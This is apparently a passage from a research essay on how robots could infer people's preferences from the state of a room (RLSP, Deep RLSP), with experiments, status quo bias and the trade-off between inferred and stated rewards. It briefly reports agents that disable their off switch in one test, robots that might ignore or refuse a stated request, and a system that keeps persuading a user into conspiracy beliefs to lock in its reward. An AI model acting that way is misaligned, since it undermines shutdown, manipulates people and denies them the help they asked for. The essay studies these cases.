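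Krakovna and colleagues did not run RLSP, but they expected it to interfere in changing environments because it also uses the starting state as its baseline. They are right about any feature to which RLSP has given a weight, as with Alice's chair, but RLSP gives little or no weight to things that would have turned out the same whatever Alice wanted. In the 2019 paper's toy-train room, for instance, RLSP put no weight on the train's position, while an agent penalised for every departure from the features of s_0 broke the train to stop it moving. Whether RLSP would take the sushi therefore depends on how the dish got there. If the belt brings dishes round regardless of what anyone does, the robot can infer nothing about Alice's preferences from their position. But if Alice had put the dish on the belt herself just before the robot started up, the robot might infer that she likes to have sushi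 on the belt, and keep the dish from the customer.

### When the starting state is already out of reach

A simpler penalty would penalise the agent only for making the baseline state itself harder to reach. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a world where a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck permanently, and a slightly longer route leaves it where the agent can still move it. On either route, the agent and the box can never both return to their starting positions. The agent therefore received the full penalty on both routes and took the short one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, because pushing the box into a corner makes many more states unreachable.

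Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, a plain-language account of the work, calls this a "what the hell effect", in which the agent has no reason to avoid further irreversible changes after the first. The degenerate reward that gives 1 to s_0 and 0 to every other state would have the same effect. A robot with that reward would protect the room until somebody chipped a cup, and would then have no reason to protect anything. If the reward were a weighted sum of features, the robot would still have a reason to protect the rest of the room.

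In Krakovna's account, the agent with the simpler penalty, which tried to keep its starting state reachable, took the sushi dish off the belt. In the paper's revised version, the corresponding agent left the dish alone, but only because its starting state was unreachable and it received the full penalty whatever it did.

Strongly favouring the starting state can also be useful. In another test, the agent could disable its off switch to reach its goal without interruption. All the agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone, probably because disabling it was irreversible. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for lost possibilities disabled the switch, while agents penalised for any difference, including gained possibilities, did not. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every difference can also make an agent less able to bring about changes people want.

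### Carrying on with what somebody started

The apple-collection room has three trees and a basket, which was empty when Alice began and holds two apples in s_0. From this, RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples on the trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple. The robot then went on picking apples without being asked.

The inferred reward gives apples on the trees a negative weight because every apple that Alice put in the basket came off a tree. Her behaviour therefore fits a dislike of apples on trees as well as it fits a liking for apples in the basket. The mistake was harmless in this room because the robot would harvest apples under either preference. In an orchard without a basket, the same robot might pick all the apples and drop them on the ground.

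Shah and colleagues ran penalised agents in the same room. The agent penalised for every departure from the features of s_0 did nothing, since it could never score above zero, and an agent with a relative reachability penalty did not harvest either. The clearest difference between an inferred reward and a penalty on change is that the inferred reward gave the agent a task, while the penalties could only deter it from changing things.

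The weight the robot places on harvesting apples depends on what it assumes about Alice's past. If it allows that the basket may already have held an apple or two when she started, it infers a smaller weight, because she may have picked fewer apples herself, but it still harvests well. If it wrongly believes that she had 100 steps to pick her two apples, it concludes that she didn't care much about them, and it harvests less well. The same mistake makes it more careful with vases, because a vase that survives 100 steps is stronger evidence that she wants it intact than one that survives ten.

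The robot has no reason to undo its work so that it can repeat it. Lindner and colleagues mention that an agent rewarded each time it sweeps up rubbish might tip the rubbish out and sweep it up again. The apple reward depends mainly on how many apples are in the basket at each step, so a robot that emptied the basket to refill it would lose points. But Shah and colleagues were not sure they wanted a robot to pick up tasks in this way at all, because it might do the inferred task instead of the one Alice had set.

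### Deep RLSP

RLSP could evaluate every possible past in these rooms because they are tiny. Lindner and colleagues wanted to make the same inference for simulated robots whose joints move continuously, so no program could list all their states. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples a few hundred likely pasts instead.

Inferring the reward first requires features of the state, which the designers had written by hand for the small rooms. Lindner and colleagues instead trained a neural network to represent each state as 30 numbers from which a second network could reconstruct it. In most of the environments they trained only on data from random movements, so the features contained no information about the task. The reward is a weighted sum of these numbers.

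The algorithm then simulates backwards from s_0. One network takes a state and predicts the action that led to it. Another takes the state and that action and predicts the previous state. By alternating between the two, the algorithm reconstructs a past one step at a time. From the earliest state of each reconstructed past, it then simulates forwards, using an agent it has trained to maximise the reward given by the current weights θ. As in RLSP, the algorithm updates the weights using the difference in features between the reconstructed pasts and the forward simulations. It repeats this process many times, starting with one-step pasts and working up to ten steps. Lindner and colleagues tried pasts of up to thirty steps, but the results were worse, probably because small errors in each backward step add up.

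This procedure could also learn a policy of doing nothing. The original RLSP uses knowledge of where Alice began to work out what she did. If she is leaving San Francisco airport, for example, the flight she took depends on whether she set out from New York or Tokyo. Deep RLSP does not use this knowledge, so in principle it could reconstruct a past in which she began in s_0 and never did anything. If the forward simulation also did nothing, it would match that past perfectly and the weights would stop changing.

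Lindner and colleagues warn of this possibility but did not find it to be a problem in their experiments. They also tried a version that gave more weight to pasts with a plausible beginning, and it performed about the same. This is only mildly reassuring for household robots. Most of the experiments involved bodies that were running, hopping or balancing, which, unlike a tidy living room, can't stay in the same state if the agent does nothing.

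### When staying the same means moving

These experiments are the most direct test of an agent that maximises only an inferred reward. Lindner and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward for a skill, took one state, s_0, from its performance, and gave that state to Deep RLSP. They then trained a new agent on the inferred reward alone and measured how well it did on the true reward. They compared this with AverageFeatures, the crude baseline that takes its reward weights from the features of s_0 and so rewards states that resemble s_0.

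The table shows average scores over three runs, with standard errors in brackets. The cheetah is a simulated two-legged runner and the hopper has a single leg. The hopper scores come from a version of the test that deducts points for a fall instead of ending the attempt.

| Skill | Trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) |
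| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) |
| Hopper moving forwards | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) |

The method that ignores the past did better than Deep RLSP on everything except the pendulum. On the backward-running cheetah, it reached 93% of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, while Deep RLSP reached 43%. With only three runs, the differences for the forward-running cheetah and the hopper could easily be due to chance, but the difference for the backward-running cheetah is less likely to be.

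The cheetah keeps running even when it is rewarded only for resembling a single state, s_0. Lindner and colleagues explain that a state in this simulator includes the speed of the body and joints as well as their positions. The cheetah in s_0 is moving backwards at speed, so it has to keep running to stay like s_0. The status quo that the inferred reward favours is therefore a movement. A weighted sum of features can also reward going beyond s_0, as it does with apples. If higher speed means a higher score, the inferred reward favours running faster than in the sample, as does the true reward.

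AverageFeatures may have failed to balance the pendulum because the best state, leaning neither left nor right, lies in the middle of the range, and a weighted sum tends to push a feature towards one end. Deep RLSP was not reliable either. It averaged 303 over three runs with a standard error of 299, which is possible only if one run scored about 900 and the other two scored almost nothing. Lindner and colleagues also helped Deep RLSP with this task by including examples of expert balancing in the data for its networks, because random movements make the pendulum fall too quickly for the networks to learn what balance looks like.

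Simulating the past helped more with unusual skills. From a single state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and hop slowly forwards, though it sometimes fell over. AverageFeatures produced nothing resembling the skill. Jumping was harder to learn from one state because a body in mid-air could be partway through many different movements. With 50 states, Deep RLSP came fairly close to the original jump. Lindner and colleagues judged these skills by watching videos because there was no true reward to score them against.

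The inferred reward was good enough to guide an agent towards these skills, but Lindner and colleagues also noticed that optimising it harder made the skills worse. The best agents were the ones Deep RLSP had trained only briefly, while it was still adjusting the reward. When they trained agents on the finished reward for much longer, the jumping cheetah moved very erratically, and the balancing one tended to fall over or do forward flips.

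In all these experiments, the agent that produced s_0 and the agent that learned from it had the same body, which makes it easy to repeat the behaviour that led to the state. A household robot on wheels would have to pursue Alice's goals by different means than she does.

The reward inferred by AverageFeatures can also favour both staying in place and continuing a task, even when the two conflict. Lindner and colleagues ran AverageFeatures in the apple-collection room, where s_0 has apples in the basket and the robot in a particular spot. The robot was rewarded for resembling s_0, both by putting apples in the basket and by staying in that spot. It picked apples but avoided the furthest tree.

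### Arrangements that robots and software extend

More recent systems also learn from how people have arranged their things. They mostly predict where an object should go instead of maximising an inferred reward, and their designers usually decide in advance which objects the systems may touch.

Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, collected six arrangements of fridges, pantries, shelves and similar furniture from each of 72 people. Their system, which uses the language model GPT-4, was given five of a person's arrangements and a partly filled version of the sixth, and had to place the remaining objects. Its placements matched the person's for 59% of the objects. A model given only the partly filled scene, which is closest to inferring preferences from s_0, matched 37%, and 31% on kinds of furniture that were missing from its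 training data. That model was also smaller and of a different type, so the extra evidence accounts for only part of the gap.

These robots add to an arrangement without moving what is already there, because the task lets them place only new objects. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would move existing objects if they could. The data do suggest that a robot should not infer too much from exact positions. People put the same item in different places on different occasions, and when 108 online raters compared the models' arrangements, they tolerated most variations. They objected mainly to items placed in a special spot where they didn't belong, such as the vegetable drawer.

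Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, gave the robot the option of leaving an object unplaced. In their tests, the method behind Ramachandruni and Chernova's system, run with a newer language model, left alone only 22% of the objects that should have stayed unplaced and placed the other 78%, which is the opposite of a status quo bias. A much smaller model, trained separately on each household's past arrangements, left 56% of such objects alone, but it was worse at placing the objects that should have been placed (17% correct, against 30%). Another language model had invented the households, and Collin and Ayub caution that the data do not represent validated human preferences.

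They also put some objects in the wrong place before the robot began. When two of the ten objects were misplaced, the language model's overall accuracy fell from 24.3% to 22.9%, and the small model's accuracy hardly changed. But they scored only the objects the robot still had to place, so the result doesn't show whether a robot would correct an existing mistake or preserve it.

Software agents can extend arrangements of documents in much the same way. *PaperRouter-Agent* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes a language-model agent that files research papers in a person's own folders. A folder called "3D" could mean many things, so the agent reads some of the papers already in the folder to find out what the owner uses it for. Five research students each filed 20 papers with the agent's help. Its first suggestion covered 61% of the correct folders on average, compared with 39% for a version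 that read only the folder names.

Zhou and colleagues designed the agent to understand the folders and not to rebuild them. It can suggest only existing folders, or decline to suggest any, and the owner makes the final choice. This protects a system that somebody has built up over years. But a student who takes up a new subject will get suggestions based on her old ones until she makes a new folder. Folders such as "To Read" remained difficult because they depend on what the owner intends to do, which the agent can't learn from the papers' subjects.

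Some designers avoid the inference altogether. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for household robots, includes a tidying task in which the robot receives a written record of where each object belongs. The robot has to return misplaced objects and leave the rest alone. The record lets it tell a mess from a deliberate arrangement, which a robot with only s_0 often can't do, but somebody has to write the record and keep it up to date.

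*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) uses a household's routine as evidence instead of a single arrangement. A language model receives a timed log of which objects people moved on earlier occasions, along with an incomplete log of the current day, and predicts what the robot should move next. As with the cheetah, preserving the status quo requires movement. In one log the chessboard goes from the bookshelf to the table at 18:00 and back at 19:00, so a robot that keeps to the household's habits has to move it twice.

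## When favouring the present state is correct and when it is a mistake

Suppose Alice's room holds ten objects, and each has five possible places, only one of which is right. Alice has put nine objects in the right place. If a robot picks an object at random and moves it to a different place at random, it makes the room worse nine times in ten and better one time in forty. If nobody had arranged the room, about two objects would be in the right place by luck, and a random move would be as likely to help as to harm.

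Shah and colleagues rely on this difference when they write that acting is more likely to ruin s_0 than doing nothing. This is a good reason for a robot to avoid side effects, but a much weaker reason to refuse a request. Alice doesn't choose her requests at random, and will ask the robot to move the one object that is in the wrong place.

An agent that maximises an imperfect reward function tends to find states that score well for reasons nobody intended. Shah has tentatively suggested, as another advantage, that a reward inferred from s_0 may be harder to exploit in this way, because it tends to favour keeping things the same. He was comparing RLSP with inverse reinforcement learning from records of many people's behaviour, and he still guessed that the records would work better, since small errors in the robot's model of the world can badly distort what RLSP infers. Lindner and colleagues'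 experiments with simulated cheetahs give a further reason for doubt, since longer training on the inferred reward made the cheetahs' unusual skills worse. But the inferred reward in those experiments favoured movement, so they don't show what would happen in a room where it favours stillness.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) propose a way to check whether a preference for the present is justified. They ask whether people who think raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall also think lowering it would be good. Most would say no, which commits them to the view that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. A quantity that can take many values usually has few local optima, so it would be surprising if the present value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord conclude that anyone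 who rejects both changes should explain why, and that we should suspect status quo bias if they don't.

Suppose a robot infers a reward that rates both a warmer and a cooler house as worse than the present 20 degrees. This rating is reasonable if Alice can easily adjust the thermostat, since she would have done so had she felt cold or hot. The robot would not have the same reason to favour the present height of a shelf that a previous tenant put up. Alice never chose that height, and changing it would take her a drill and an afternoon.

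Some preferences for the present pass the test. Bostrom and Ord's example is the size of the human heart relative to the body. If a larger or smaller heart had been better, evolution would probably have produced it. They accept this argument only under four conditions: the quantity plays the same role today as it did for our ancestors, the trade-offs have not changed, evolution had time to find the best value, and the value that was best for reproduction is also best for human well-being. They think these conditions may hold for hearts but do not hold for intelligence.

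Alice's own activity, rather than evolution, shaped her room, but similar conditions apply. She must still want what she wanted when she arranged the room. Changing something must be about as hard for the robot as it was for her. She must have had the time, knowledge and power to get the room as she wanted it, and her actions must have served her own preferences. If any of these conditions doesn't hold, the inference from s_0 can fail.

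Keeping things as they are can also be right when a better state is possible, because switching or deciding takes effort, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser allowed. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, adds uncertainty about the alternatives as another reason, and argues that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with one that had done better in blind tastings, and customers objected to losing the old one. Alice might likewise refuse to exchange her vase for a finer one, but a robot that only counts broken vases would treat the exchange as harmless.

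Nebel treats failing the reversal test as fallible evidence of an irrational bias. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought. For a robot, its main use is to show that the designer has to explain why Alice's past behaviour would have brought this particular feature of the room close to what she wants.

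### When the room is poor evidence

The state of a room is poor evidence of what people want if, like Bob, they have been too busy to tidy it. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case, in which Alice has nine days to do a tedious piece of work, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They compared two models for inferring how much she cares about finishing. The first assumes that she is noisily rational, so she would normally start at once if the paper mattered to her. After she has relaxed for six days, this model assigns a very high probability to her not caring about it. The second model allows that she may give too much weight to immediate comfort, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring. A robot that starts up on the sixth day, finds a blank page and assumes that Alice is noisily rational could make the same mistake as the first model.

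Alice may also be partway through a plan. Shah imagines a robot that starts up the day before she moves house and finds her living room full of packing boxes. RLSP assumes that Alice stops acting when the robot arrives, so the robot cannot interpret the boxes as preparation for the move and may infer that she likes having them there. On moving day, it would then have a reason to carry them back inside. Shah calls RLSP's assumption a mistake that he and his colleagues noticed too late to redo the work.

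A model in which Alice keeps acting would at least allow the right explanation. But Steinhardt and Evans warn that long plans are easy to misread. If someone spends 99 days on dull work to reach a goal on day 100, a model in which she enjoys dull work will predict her behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

People also keep arrangements that they might not choose if they were starting fresh. Bostrom and Ord cite a survey that asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some of the customers had a much more reliable supply than others. In the group with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. As with the Harvard health plans, much of the difference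 between the groups may have come from what each was used to.

RLSP assumes that only one person has shaped a room, but several may have. If Alice likes 18 degrees, Bob likes 22 and they settle on 20, the robot will infer the preferences of an imaginary person who likes 20. Leaving the setting at 20 is sensible while both are at home, but if Bob goes away for a week, Alice will want it changed.

### Things that were never in Alice's power

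In other cases the robot gives the present state too little protection. Shah and colleagues tested this in a room where the vase was far from Alice's shortest route to her door but directly on the robot's route to the purple door. When the robot knew where Alice had started, RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, because she would hardly ever have gone near the vase whatever she thought of it. The robot broke the vase, while agents with a penalty on change went around it.

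The robot also avoided the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started and treated every position as equally likely. It therefore considered that she might have started at the purple door, from which the shortest route to her own door would have broken the vase. Knowing less about her improved the result, but only because the robot inferred that she had chosen to avoid a vase she had never been likely to touch.

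The same problem affects things that nobody can change. Shah points out that people have no influence over quasars, so the state of the quasars reveals nothing about what people want. The atmosphere is a more worrying example, because people want it to contain oxygen, but RLSP would not infer this preference, since the oxygen is there despite what people do. Shah adds that RLSP might even infer that people want more carbon dioxide, since their activities produce it. Favouring the present state is justified here on Bostrom and Ord's evolutionary grounds, because people evolved to breathe this air, but their past actions don't reveal that preference. Shah and colleagues think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems.

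### The effort of moving a box

Even when Alice could have changed something, the effort may have put her off. Suppose a heavy box is in her hallway. She would gain 3 points from having it in the cellar but lose 5 from the effort of carrying it down. The robot finds the box in the hallway and considers it equally likely that she would gain 3 points from having it in the cellar or that she doesn't care where it is.

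If the robot ignores the effort of moving the box, it expects a noisily rational Alice to leave the box with probability 1/(1 + e³), or 0.047, if she wants it moved, and half the time if she is indifferent. If the robot includes the effort, it calculates that moving the box is worth −2 to Alice if she wants it moved and −5 if she is indifferent, so she will probably leave it in both cases.

| | Effort ignored | Effort included |
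|---|---|---|
| Chance that the box stays if Alice wants it moved | 0.047 | 0.88 |
| Chance that the box stays if she is indifferent | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Evidence for indifference | about 10 to 1 | about 1.1 to 1 |
| Belief that she wants it moved, starting from 50% | 9% | 47% |

More observation makes the mistake worse. If Alice had faced the same choice on five separate days and left the box each time, a robot that ignored the effort would count this as evidence of about 130,000 to 1 for indifference, while one that included the effort would count it as less than 2 to 1.

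The effect on status quo bias is clearer if we add a third possibility, that Alice likes the box in the hallway and would lose 3 points if it moved. Suppose the robot starts out considering all three possibilities equally likely, then observes a single choice. If it ignores the effort of moving the box, it estimates that Alice would lose 1.8 points on average if the box moved. If it includes the effort, the estimate falls to 0.12 points, so nearly all of its preference for the box's present position came from overlooking how heavy the box is.

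This mistake would do no harm if the robot found the box as hard to move as Alice does. Moving it would then lose 5 points and gain at most 3, so leaving it would be right whatever she wanted. But people buy robots partly to do what they find difficult. If the robot can carry the box easily, it needs to know whether Alice would like the result, and her failure to move it is almost no evidence either way. So a robot with abilities Alice lacks has to model her limits, and where these explain her behaviour, it will often need to ask her what she wants.

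### Wrong beliefs about a person's options

If Alice could not lift the box, moving it was never one of her options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

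Freedman and colleagues tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. They used four small grid worlds containing lava and a goal worth 2 points. A simulated person chose the best route from her list of options. The robot inferred her reward from that route twice, once using her real list and once using a wrong one, and planned its own route each time. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong list, so negative regret means the error helped. They drew 24 random pairs of lists for each kind of error.

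| The robot's list of the person's options | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, others added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, because the robot's best plan often stayed the same. The first two averages are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either list, and the two lists are as likely to be swapped as not. Then each case in which the error harms the robot has a mirror image in which it helps by the same amount, so the expected regret is zero.

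The result in the last row of the table is far worse because the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. In one case, both of the person's routes were long and crossed a lot of lava, and she took the slightly better one. The robot's list included her route, but the other routes on it were shorter and crossed less lava, so the robot concluded that she wanted a long walk through lava. A few extreme cases like this raised the average loss, and the largest loss was nearly 25 points.

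Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list, which makes this worst case less likely. But when a robot is learning from a room, adding states that Alice could not have brought about makes it treat her as having rejected them, and so infer a stronger preference for s_0. The box that she cannot lift belongs in the fourth row of the table, where the average harm was modest. However, the experiments used demonstrated routes and mostly random lists of options, so they don't show how much harm this error would do in a real house, where the things people cannot do follow a pattern.

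### Preferences that change

A robot that infers Alice's reward once and never revises it also assumes that her preferences won't change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when preferences do change, sometimes because of the machine. In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he wants to see all the time if he believes in them and never if he doesn't. If the system learns his reward while he is a believer, its best policy under that reward is to keep showing him conspiracy theories and to persuade him again if he stops believing.

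Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Relearning the reward periodically may not help, because Bob will still be a believer and will express the same preference. A household robot could create a similar loop if it put Alice's room back in order every night and inferred her preferences from its state every morning, because it would be treating its own work as evidence of what she wants.

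Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences a machine should serve. All eight either rewarded undesirable influence in some situations or were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. One of the cautious rules allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. If Alice wants the chair on the right today but might one day want it on the left, a robot following this rule could not move it to the right. The robot would favour the present state even if it had inferred nothing from s_0.

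### Doing better than the person

Shah also gives a more general argument for mostly leaving things alone, which is that an agent cannot exceed human performance without a good model of human mistakes. If Alice has already done as well as the robot can, the robot has little reason to change what she left.

Paul Christiano develops the underlying argument by imagining a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. If the machine models her perfectly and acts on that model, it will reproduce her behaviour, including her errors. To do better, it needs a model of which parts of her behaviour were mistakes, and the table doesn't mark them. Christiano therefore calls this error model "the main affair". He thinks simple error models are good enough for a narrow task such as driving somewhere, but probably not for designing a city or running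 a company.

However, even a very simple model of a person's errors can be enough for a robot to choose better than the person it is helping. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019), a person repeatedly asks for one of several options, and a robot decides which one she gets. The robot sees her requests but not how much she enjoys the results. If she knows which option is best and asks for it more often than any other, the robot can give her the option she has requested most. Someone who picks the better of two options 75% of the time will, on her own, choose wrongly in a quarter of all rounds. With the robot's help, the expected total number of mistakes stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds they play. The robot needs to assume only that her mistakes are random and less common than her correct choices.

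A robot that sees only s_0 has fewer chances to average out mistakes. If nine cups are in the cupboard and one is on the stairs, it can guess that the one on the stairs was left there by mistake, provided it treats the cups alike. With a single vase, it has no others to compare. Averaging also fails when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. Alice put off her paper on eight of the nine days, so her most frequent choice was the mistake.

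People who are still finding out what they like also make mistakes of this kind. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone trying out different desk arrangements. They prove that if she always asks for whichever arrangement has worked best so far, and the robot always gives her the one she has requested most, the two can settle permanently on a worse one. As long as she most often requests the arrangement with the best average result, the robot can prevent this by occasionally making her try each of the others, which means disturbing an arrangement she appears to prefer.

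Shah's argument also leaves out improvements that come from greater ability. A robot that finds five books on the shelf and fifteen on the floor can finish the job without any theory of Alice's mistakes. It can also carry the box to the cellar once it understands that she left it because it was heavy. The argument is strongest when Alice had the same abilities as the robot and enough time to finish. Then anything the robot could improve is a mistake she made, and the robot needs some way to recognise it.

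Learning to recognise people's biases from behaviour alone is difficult. In an interview on the AXRP podcast (2020), Shah described experiments that tried to learn a person's way of planning and her reward together, without further assumptions. The two together reproduced her behaviour, but the reward was close to arbitrary, and agents that optimised it earned about zero on average, as they would have with a random reward. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, conclude that agents will need a middle ground between learning people's biases from data and relying on known ones, at least for the foreseeable future. A designer who wants a robot to tell Bob's neglected mess from an arrangement he likes will therefore have to build in some knowledge of why people leave things undone.

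## Adding the inferred reward to a stated task

If Alice asks for the chair to go on the right, a robot that maximises only the inferred reward stands still, and one that maximises only the stated reward will walk through the vase if that is quicker. Shah and colleagues therefore added the two rewards together:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λθ_spec

θ_Alice contains the weights that the robot inferred from s_0, θ_spec contains the weights of the stated reward, and λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The robot then plans as if θ_final were what Alice wanted.

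λ works like an exchange rate between the two kinds of points. If λ is 2, one point of stated reward makes up for the loss of two points of inferred reward. If λ is zero, the robot ignores its instructions, and as λ grows it behaves more and more like a robot that has only its instructions. Suppose Alice's request gives 1 point for every step the chair spends on the right. The room as the robot found it is worth 1.25 points per step, and the same room with the chair moved is worth 0.94 + λ, so the robot moves the chair if λ is greater than 0.31.

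### The box and the vase

The choice of λ is harder when something breakable is in the way. Suppose Alice asks the robot to carry a box across the room. The robot has inferred a weight of 0.94 both on the box being in its present place and on the vase being intact. The stated reward is 1 point for every step the box spends in its new place. While carrying the box, the robot can save 3 steps by walking through the vase, which will then be broken for the remaining 10 steps of the job.

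For each step the box spends in its new place, the robot gains λ points and loses 0.94, so it moves the box only if λ is above 0.94. If it takes the shortcut, it gains 3λ points and loses 10 × 0.94 = 9.4, so it spares the vase only if λ is below about 3.13. Between those limits, the robot moves the box and spares the vase, as Alice would want.

Suppose the weight on the vase is only 0.2, perhaps because Alice seldom walked past it, so its survival is weaker evidence. Taking the shortcut then loses the robot 2 points, and it spares the vase only if λ is below 0.67. But it still moves the box only if λ is above 0.94, so no value of λ makes it do both.

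| λ | Vase weight 0.94 | Vase weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Leaves the box where it is | Leaves the box where it is |
| 2 | Moves the box and spares the vase | Moves the box and breaks the vase |
| 4 | Moves the box and breaks the vase | Moves the box and breaks the vase |

θ_Alice makes the robot avoid moving the box, which is status quo bias, but it also makes the robot protect the vase, which is the reason for inferring a reward. Raising λ weakens both effects.

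The lower limit of 0.94 ignores the time the robot spends carrying the box, when the box is in neither place. If the job lasts 12 steps and the careful route delivers the box with six steps left, six steps of stated reward must outweigh the inferred reward for leaving the box alone for all 12, and the lower limit doubles to 1.88. Both limits are easier to meet in a longer job. Over 102 steps, the vase would stay broken for 100 of them, and the robot would behave well for any λ between about 1.0 and 31, or between 1.0 and 6.7 if the vase weight were 0.2. A λ of 5 would therefore protect the vase during a long job but not during a short one.

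The right λ also depends on the prior. In the room with one vase, Gaussian priors with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 10 gave vase weights of 1.08, 2.0 and 3.5. With those weights, the largest λ at which the agent spares the vase on the 12-step job would be 3.6, 6.7 and 11.7 respectively.

### Tests in small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the additive rule in their five small rooms, where they knew the true reward and could measure how much of it each agent earned. In the four rooms below, the stated reward is higher at the purple door. They compared RLSP with an agent that had only the stated reward, one with a penalty on any deviation from the features of s_0, and one with a relative reachability penalty, which discourages putting states out of reach. The table shows the results when RLSP knew where Alice had started.

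| Agent | Room with vase | Toy train | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward alone | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty on deviation | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Fails | Succeeds |
| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Fails | Succeeds |
| RLSP plus stated reward | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

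We learn little from the room with the vase about which method is best, because any reason to leave things alone protects the vase there. RLSP gave broken vases a negative weight, as expected. It also gave carpets a small positive weight, since Alice's likely routes to her door usually crossed one.

In the second room, a toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The agent with a penalty on deviation broke the train immediately to keep it in place. The relative reachability agent left the train alone because breaking it is irreversible. RLSP's inferred reward depended only on whether the train was broken, not on where it was, so its robot took the same route as the relative reachability agent.

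There is a misprint in the formula for the deviation agent. Shah and colleagues give its reward as

R_final(s) = θ_spec·f(s) + λ‖f(s) − f(s_0)‖

where the last term measures how far the features have moved from their values in s_0. With a positive λ, this formula would pay the agent for changing things, so the plus sign should be a minus. Their account of the apple-collection room confirms this, since they explain that the agent did nothing there because its reward could never be positive. λ also works in the opposite direction here. A larger λ makes the deviation agent more cautious, whereas in the additive rule for RLSP it makes the robot readier to change things.

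### When the robot has to use something up

The battery room tests whether an agent can recognise a side effect that Alice would welcome. The train can't break, but it stops after ten steps unless it gets a new battery. Alice has already used one of her two batteries, and nobody will replace them. The true reward favours keeping the train running and being at the purple door. The stated reward covers both in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version.

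The agent with only the stated reward succeeds in the easy version, where that reward is complete, but lets the train stop in the hard one. Both penalised agents treat using the battery as a side effect to avoid. In the easy version, the reward for a running train outweighs the penalty if the penalty is small enough, but in the hard version the stated reward gives them no reason to use the battery. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened without it is not penalised for the stopped train, because the train would have stopped anyway.

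RLSP, which had inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, was the only method to solve the hard version. Its robot picked up the battery and stayed at the purple door, leaving only to deliver the battery to the train. This is the best evidence in the 2019 paper that an inferred reward can do more than restrain an agent during a stated task.

RLSP also inferred that Alice did not want batteries, because a wish to get rid of batteries and a wish to keep the train running explain s_0 almost equally well. Either preference leads to the right action in this room, but in a room with a working train and a bin, the same weights might lead a robot to throw the spare batteries away.

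### How to choose λ

Shah and colleagues tuned λ for every method, including the penalties. This makes the comparison fairer, because a method's failure in the table isn't merely the result of a badly chosen λ. But a success shows only that some value of λ works, not that a designer could find that value without knowing the true reward, or that it would suit another room or task.

Lindner and colleagues faced this problem when they ran Deep RLSP in the same rooms, using the designers' features instead of learned ones. They write that there is "no clear way to set λ" because it depends on the scales of the rewards. In their version, λ multiplies the inferred reward instead of the stated one, so the robot follows only the stated reward when λ = 0. They scaled the inferred reward to a standard size, then raised λ from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. With this procedure, Deep RLSP behaved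 the same as RLSP in every room.

The procedure relies on knowing that the stated reward is bad. Lindner and colleagues knew this because the stated rewards in the test rooms were designed to encourage the wrong behaviour. But Alice's instructions will often be fine as they are. If she asks for the box and there is no vase on the route, the first change the procedure produces is that the robot stops moving the box. The same happens in the 12-step job with a vase weight of 0.2, where the robot gives up on the box before it starts to spare the vase. With a vase weight of 0.94, the first change is that the robot takes the detour, which is the right behaviour.

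### What the robot assumes about Alice's past

When RLSP was given Alice's starting position, no choice of λ would have made the robot spare the vase far from her route. The largest λ at which the robot spares a vase is proportional to the vase's inferred weight, which in this case was close to zero. The robot spared that vase only when RLSP treated all of Alice's possible starting positions as equally likely.

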